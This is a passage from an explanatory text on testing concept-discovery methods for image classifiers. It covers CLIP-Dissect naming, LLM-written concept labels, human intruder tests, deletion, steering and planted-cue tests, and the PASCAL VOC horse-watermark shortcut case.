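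Some of the stability may come from how training starts. In the published code, each dictionary vector begins at one of the k-means centres. If all runs used the same centres in the same order, they also began with the same dictionary. The paper gives a mathematical bound on how far two archetypal dictionaries can differ. Even when the data are identical, the bound is loose enough to hold for any two dictionaries made from averages of those data, so it doesn't guarantee agreement.

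### Stable answers that are wrong

Without the relaxation, an archetypal SAE could not recover wheel and window from the two crops at the start of this section. Its concepts must be averages of the crops, (1, 1, 3) and (0.5, 2, 3), and no such average contains only one of the two concepts. The only two averages that can rebuild both crops without negative weights are the crops themselves, so every run that fits the data exactly would return A and B, with a perfect stability score. The relaxed version could move towards wheel and window only as far as its correction allows.

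To test correctness directly, the researchers generated pictures of single objects, such as different gems, and combined four in each collage. They made 12 datasets with 9 to 20 objects each and trained dictionaries with one latent per object. For each object, they found the latent and threshold that best predicted whether a collage contained it. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 94.8% for the archetypal SAE, 94.5% for RA-SAE, 81.4% for the TopK SAE and 76.8% for k-means.

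Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20, so the weaker results are less impressive than they look. The archetypal SAEs did well even though no collage shows an object alone, perhaps because each object appears with many different ones. An average of all the collages with a ruby still contains the ruby at full strength, while the other objects blend into a common background. If a ruby always appeared with a pearl, the average would contain both at full strength.

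## Naming discovered concepts and testing whether the model uses them

A discovery method returns each concept as an unnamed list of numbers. Someone still has to decide what the numbers represent, so discovery only postpones human judgement. The name they choose may fit only part of the pattern, just as a CAV, which is named in advance, may include something its name doesn't cover. Even a correct name doesn't show that the classifier uses the concept, so that has to be tested separately.

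### Naming by the strongest examples

Researchers usually name a direction by looking at the pictures or patches where it is most active and asking what they share. These examples are a small and unusual sample. Suppose a direction is active in 1,000 pictures. The top 20 all show landing gear and have an average value of 5, while most of the other 980 show engines, and the average value across those 980 is 1. The top 20 then account for 100 of the total activity of 1,080, so the name "landing gear" is based on about 9% of it. The other 91% may matter more to a class score that adds up many small values.

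Oikarinen and Weng (2022) discuss this weakness in *CLIP-Dissect* and show a wider range of pictures for some units. A stricter check measures how well the name predicts when the latent is active. If the latent is active on 1,000 pictures and only 300 of them show landing gear, the name "landing gear" misses most of what activates it, even if it fits the 20 pictures that activate it most.

### Matching directions to words

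CLIP-Dissect names a network's units automatically, using a list of words and a set of pictures that need no concept labels. CLIP first scores every picture against every word, which gives a column of scores for each word. The method then records a unit's activation for each picture, averaged over the image positions, and these activations form a column of the same length. The method names the unit with the word whose column is most similar to the unit's own. The same procedure works for a latent, or for any other direction that gives one number per picture.

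The measure of similarity makes a large difference. Cosine similarity works poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures that barely activate the unit. A better measure starts from the set *B* of pictures that activate the unit most:

score = log p(word | B) − λ log p(word)

Here p(word | B) is the product of the word's probabilities for the pictures in *B*, p(word) is its probability in general, and λ sets how strongly the score penalises common words. Suppose *B* contains two pictures of zebras. "Animal" has a probability of 0.4 for each picture and 0.3 in general, while "zebra" has 0.3 for each picture and 0.01 in general. With λ = 1, "animal" scores log 0.16 − log 0.3 = −0.63 and "zebra" scores log 0.09 − log 0.01 = 2.20. "Zebra" scores higher even though "animal" is more probable for both pictures. The version that worked best gives each picture a probability of belonging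 to *B* instead of treating it as either in or out.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the last layer of an ImageNet network, where each unit stands for a class, so its correct name is known. They used a language model to score how close in meaning each chosen word was to the class name, with a maximum score of 1.

| Word list | Similarity to the class name |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
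| 3,000 words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 words | 0.53 |
| The ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

Network Dissection scored 0.30, and MILAN, which learns to write descriptions from human captions, scored 0.28. But CLIP-Dissect is nearly perfect only when its word list already contains the answers, so it still depends on a predefined list, although a much longer one that takes less work to make. A list of common single words won't include "flap track fairing", and the method returns its best match even if no word fits. The results also depend on the pictures used. With the 20,000-word list, using small CIFAR-100 pictures instead of ImageNet pictures lowered the similarity from 0.53 to 0.37.

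The last layer is also an easy case, because training ties each of its units to a named class. Oikarinen and Weng evaluated the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units and found that 65.5% were a good match. They also report that the method sometimes picks a higher-level concept than the evidence supports. For example, a unit that responds to stripes could be named "zebra", which would lead an analyst to overestimate what the network has recognised.

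### Names written by language models

Language models can write whole phrases, so concept names don't have to come from a fixed vocabulary. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) uses language models to build a new classifier on top of CLIP. A sparse autoencoder first finds directions in CLIP's vectors for the training pictures. For each direction, a vision-language model describes the 20 pictures that activate that direction most. A second language model reads these descriptions, without the pictures, and proposes ten phrases for what they have in common.

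The prompts make some answers much more likely than others. For most datasets, the vision-language model has to identify what the picture shows, list the visual features it used to do so, and then summarise the subject's appearance. Such a description is unlikely to mention a mark in the corner of a photograph. It may also include features that are typical of the species but not visible in the picture, as may have happened with LLaVA's concept labels for birds. The second prompt describes the "neuron" as detecting a common concept and requests a single, specific explanation, with no option to answer that the pictures show two unrelated things.

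The phrases are fluent, but some fit their class loosely. In one example, the three phrases that contributed most to "Tibetan terrier" included "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes" and "an animal with a black-tipped tail". The tail phrase was also among the top three for "cock". It may describe a real pattern in both pictures, but a reader can't tell whether the score depends on the colour, the tail or something else.

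The finished classifier uses CLIP's text vectors for the chosen phrases, not the directions that the autoencoder found. It approximates each picture's vector as a weighted sum of these text vectors, discards the remainder, and predicts the class from the sum. The weights serve as concept scores. If a phrase describes an autoencoder direction badly, the classifier therefore works with a different direction, the one that CLIP assigns to the phrase.

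### Discarding concepts that look like shortcuts

Before choosing the final phrases, Gong and colleagues have a language model score each candidate from 1 to 10, and they keep those above 6. In the prompt, they ask for visible details that distinguish the classes and warn against shortcuts such as unrelated background.

This suits building a new classifier. One that recognised terns by the sea behind them would fail on a tern inland, so its designer can leave the sea out. Averaged over 11 datasets, the method classified 87.0% of pictures correctly, slightly more than LaBo and only 0.4 percentage points less than a linear classifier on CLIP's activations.

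However, a classifier can still recover a cue after the filter removes the phrase that names it. It can do this by combining several phrases with harmless names, just as it can recover what it needs from random phrases.

This is hard to avoid here because Gong and colleagues choose the number of phrases for each picture by a search that starts at 650, and CLIP's vectors have only 768 entries.

When the aim is to explain an existing classifier, the filter can hide the fault the analyst is looking for. Suppose a horse classifier gives a copyright tag in the corner of the photo three times as much weight as the horse. Discovery finds both, but the filter discards "text in the corner" and keeps "brown coat" and "rider". The explanation looks sensible but omits the feature the classifier relies on most. This happens because the language model scores whether a concept would be a good reason for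 the class, which can differ from what the classifier computes. An analyst could instead treat low-scoring concepts as suspected shortcuts and test them first.

Gong and colleagues had 39 volunteers each rate explanations for ten correctly classified pictures on a scale from 1 to 5. The volunteers judged whether the phrases were visually identifiable, described the picture and had a clear causal relationship to the prediction. The full method received better ratings overall than LaBo or a version without the filter, although LaBo did better on pictures of food. But volunteers who see only a picture, a prediction and some phrases can't check what caused the prediction, only judge whether the link is plausible. Removing phrases about the background should raise that rating even if the classifier relies on the background.

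### Whether people recognise the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues used an intruder test to check whether ACE's groups of segments are coherent. They asked 30 people to pick the odd one out from sets of six images, five of which came from the same concept. People were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts that humans had labelled in Broden. Both results are so close to the maximum that the test can't show which kind of concept is clearer. ACE also keeps only the segments nearest to each group's centre, which makes the groups look more uniform.

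In a second test, the same number of people saw four segments from one concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time, but they agreed less on what its segments had in common. When they described their choice in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym of it, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These names imply different explanations, since a classifier that relies on a face would fail on a person seen from behind.

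Fel, Picard and colleagues ran a harder intruder test for CRAFT, in which one of five crops came from another concept of the same class. The 36 machine-learning experts picked the intruder 70% of the time and the 37 other participants 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. For the sub-concepts that CRAFT finds in earlier layers, accuracy rose to 75% and 67%, though only the increase among the other participants was statistically significant. In a separate task, both groups thought that a crop fitted the sub-concept better than the broader concept about three quarters of the time.

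ACE's 99% and CRAFT's 70% are weak evidence about which method is better, because the tests used different pictures and intruders. Grobrügge and colleagues used the same matching task for every method in their 2025 comparison, and people succeeded far less often with ACE than with HU-MCD. Those scores may be somewhat high, because the researchers excluded participants who scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

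Most people can't judge concepts that separate very similar species, such as the Bohemian waxwing and the cedar waxwing in CUB, which differ only in a few details. *Less is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses expert knowledge instead of participants. The researchers took two to four distinguishing features for each of five species from a guide by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and outlined them in 300 photographs. For each feature, they scored an explanation by the IoU between the outline and the best-matching heat map. Their method condenses the heat maps of individual units into ten maps per picture, a thirtieth of the original number, and lowers this score only slightly.

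The outlines allow researchers to compare many methods without recruiting new participants. But the scores measure agreement with ornithologists, not with the classifier. If a classifier recognised waxwings by the berries on the branch, an accurate explanation would score worse than a wrong one that highlighted the wing. Taking the best match also favours methods with many maps, since a method with 300 maps is more likely than one with ten to have a map that overlaps a feature by chance.

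### Whether concepts help people predict the model

Recognising a concept is of little use if it doesn't help people understand the classifier. Fel, Picard and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people predict a classifier's answers. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without an explanation. Each participant saw only one type of explanation, and the groups for ACE and CRAFT had 22 to 32 members.

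The three tasks involved a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart, and a classifier's mistakes on red foxes and kit foxes. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three sessions. The version of CRAFT without maps showed the concepts for the class but not where they appeared in each picture.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
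|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Best heat-map method for the task | 82.5 | 85.0 | 60.0 |
| ACE | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| CRAFT without maps | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| CRAFT | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

The result for huskies and wolves is good evidence that discovered concepts can reveal a bias to people who don't know of it. CRAFT's maps added almost ten percentage points, so people benefited from seeing where a concept appeared in the picture. For leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heat map is about one point, too small to mean much with groups of this size.

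For foxes, people did worse with either concept method than with no explanation. With two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing. The concepts may have suggested a rule that didn't carry over to new pictures. None of the heat-map methods helped noticeably either, so the classifier's mistakes here may follow no rule that people can learn from 15 examples.

### Deleting and inserting concepts

Testing whether a classifier uses a concept requires hiding or revealing the concept and measuring how the output changes. In a deletion test, researchers hide concepts from most to least important and record how fast the accuracy or class score falls. In an insertion test, they start from a blank picture and reveal the concepts in the same order. If the order is right, the first few concepts should have the largest effects.

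The two tests measure different things. For example, a photograph might contain both a horse and a copyright tag, and a classifier might have learned one of two rules.

| Rule for answering "horse" | Effect of deleting the tag | Effect of inserting only the tag |
|---|---|---|
| A horse or a tag is present | None | The answer becomes "horse" |
| A horse and a tag are present | The answer is no longer "horse" | None |

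Under the first rule, a deletion test would suggest that the tag doesn't matter, although the tag alone is enough to cause a mistake. Under the second, an insertion test would miss a cue the classifier needs.

Hiding part of a picture also creates an image unlike any in the training data. Grobrügge and colleagues point out that many supposedly neutral fill colours aren't neutral for the network. Suppose hiding a concept lowers accuracy from 80% to 50%, but hiding random regions of the same size and shape lowers it to 60%. Then only 10 of the 30 percentage points lost are specific to the concept. Grobrügge and colleagues plot accuracy against the share of hidden pixels, so a method can't score better simply by choosing large regions. Their plot doesn't correct for shape, since the outline of a frog is still visible when the frog is hidden.

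For CRAFT, Fel, Picard and colleagues delete a concept from the activations, which avoids altering the image with a patch. But the rebuilt activations may also be unlike any that real pictures produce, and other concepts may carry much of the same evidence. In the aircraft classifier, for example, removing a latent had far less effect than blurring the region where it was active.

None of this tests whether a concept's name is correct. If the concept named "dirt" in the shovel example really stands for the colour brown, deleting it would lower the score for "shovel" just the same. To tell dirt from brown, the analyst would need pictures of pale dirt and of brown objects that aren't dirty.

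Fel, Picard and colleagues also applied CRAFT to a network with random weights. The concepts it found for "chain saw" were based mainly on colour and looked nothing like the engine and saw blade it had found in the trained network. This shows that CRAFT's concepts depend on what the network has learned, not only on the pictures. But a concept could pass this check and still have no effect on the class score.

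### Steering a direction

Steering changes a concept's strength instead of removing it. The analyst adds a multiple of the concept's vector to the activations, *x* + *av*, and the remaining layers compute a new output. A negative *a* weakens the concept. Steering tests a concept's name better than deletion does if the analyst uses the name to predict a particular result. In the earlier example, lowering "blue feathers" changed the model's prediction from a blue jay to a similar bird without blue plumage.

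Steering a concept too strongly can produce an effect that never occurs in practice. Suppose a class score starts to rise only when a concept's value exceeds 5, and the value never exceeds 2 in real pictures. Steering the concept to 10 would raise the score, although the concept has no influence on the classifier's normal answers. The analyst should therefore keep the value within the range found in real pictures and compare the effect with that of equally large steps in other directions.

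Steering also moves everything that the vector contains, so it can't correct for a "red" vector that includes triangles.

### Planting a cue

Deletion and steering can test only the concepts that a discovery method has found. To learn what the method misses, researchers can add a known cue to the training pictures. Adebayo and colleagues did this to test TCAV and heat maps, and the same design works for discovery methods. After confirming that the network relies on the cue, researchers run the discovery method and ask people who don't know about the cue to describe the concepts the method found.

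The test must also include networks that don't rely on the cue, because a discovery method may report a tag only because it appears in the pictures. Suppose the method reports the tag in 18 of 20 networks that use it and in 12 of 20 that don't. It has found 90% of the networks that use the tag, but only 18 of the 30 networks in which it reports the tag, or 60%, use it.

A good result with a planted cue applies mainly to similar cues. A tag is small, sharp and always the same, which makes it easy to recognise among the strongest examples. Even TCAV, which tested for the planted cues directly, had difficulty with a blurred background.

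### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known case of a cue that nobody had listed comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of 9,963 photographs that many researchers used to compare classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two models trained on it, a deep network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both recognised horses in the test pictures with high accuracy.

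Heat maps showed a difference between the classifiers that their accuracy did not reveal. For the deep network they highlighted the horse and rider, while for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag that is distinctive of that class. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the dataset's pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where the horse photographs very often had a copyright watermark. The organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC challenge did not notice this for years.

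Editing the pictures confirmed what the heat maps suggested. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the deep network's stayed almost the same. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The deep network acts as a control, since its steady score shows that cutting out the tag doesn't damage the picture in general. Editing a small tag also leaves the rest of the photograph looking natural, which covering half the animal with a patch would not.

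The researchers first noticed the tag in individual heat maps, without using a concept discovery method. They then tested whether an automatic method could find it too. Their Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) calculates a heat map for every picture of a class and clusters the maps, without any concept labels. For "horse", it produced four groups, which the researchers interpreted as a horse with a rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in upright pictures, and a tag in wide ones. The tag probably forms two groups because SpRAy compares where the evidence lies, and the tag's position differs between upright and wide pictures. ACE might well have missed the tag, because its filter tends to discard cues that appear in so few of a class's pictures.

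SpRAy also found a cue in the deep network that people had overlooked when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of other pictures. In photographs of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". When the researchers padded the borders differently, the network's output changed strongly.
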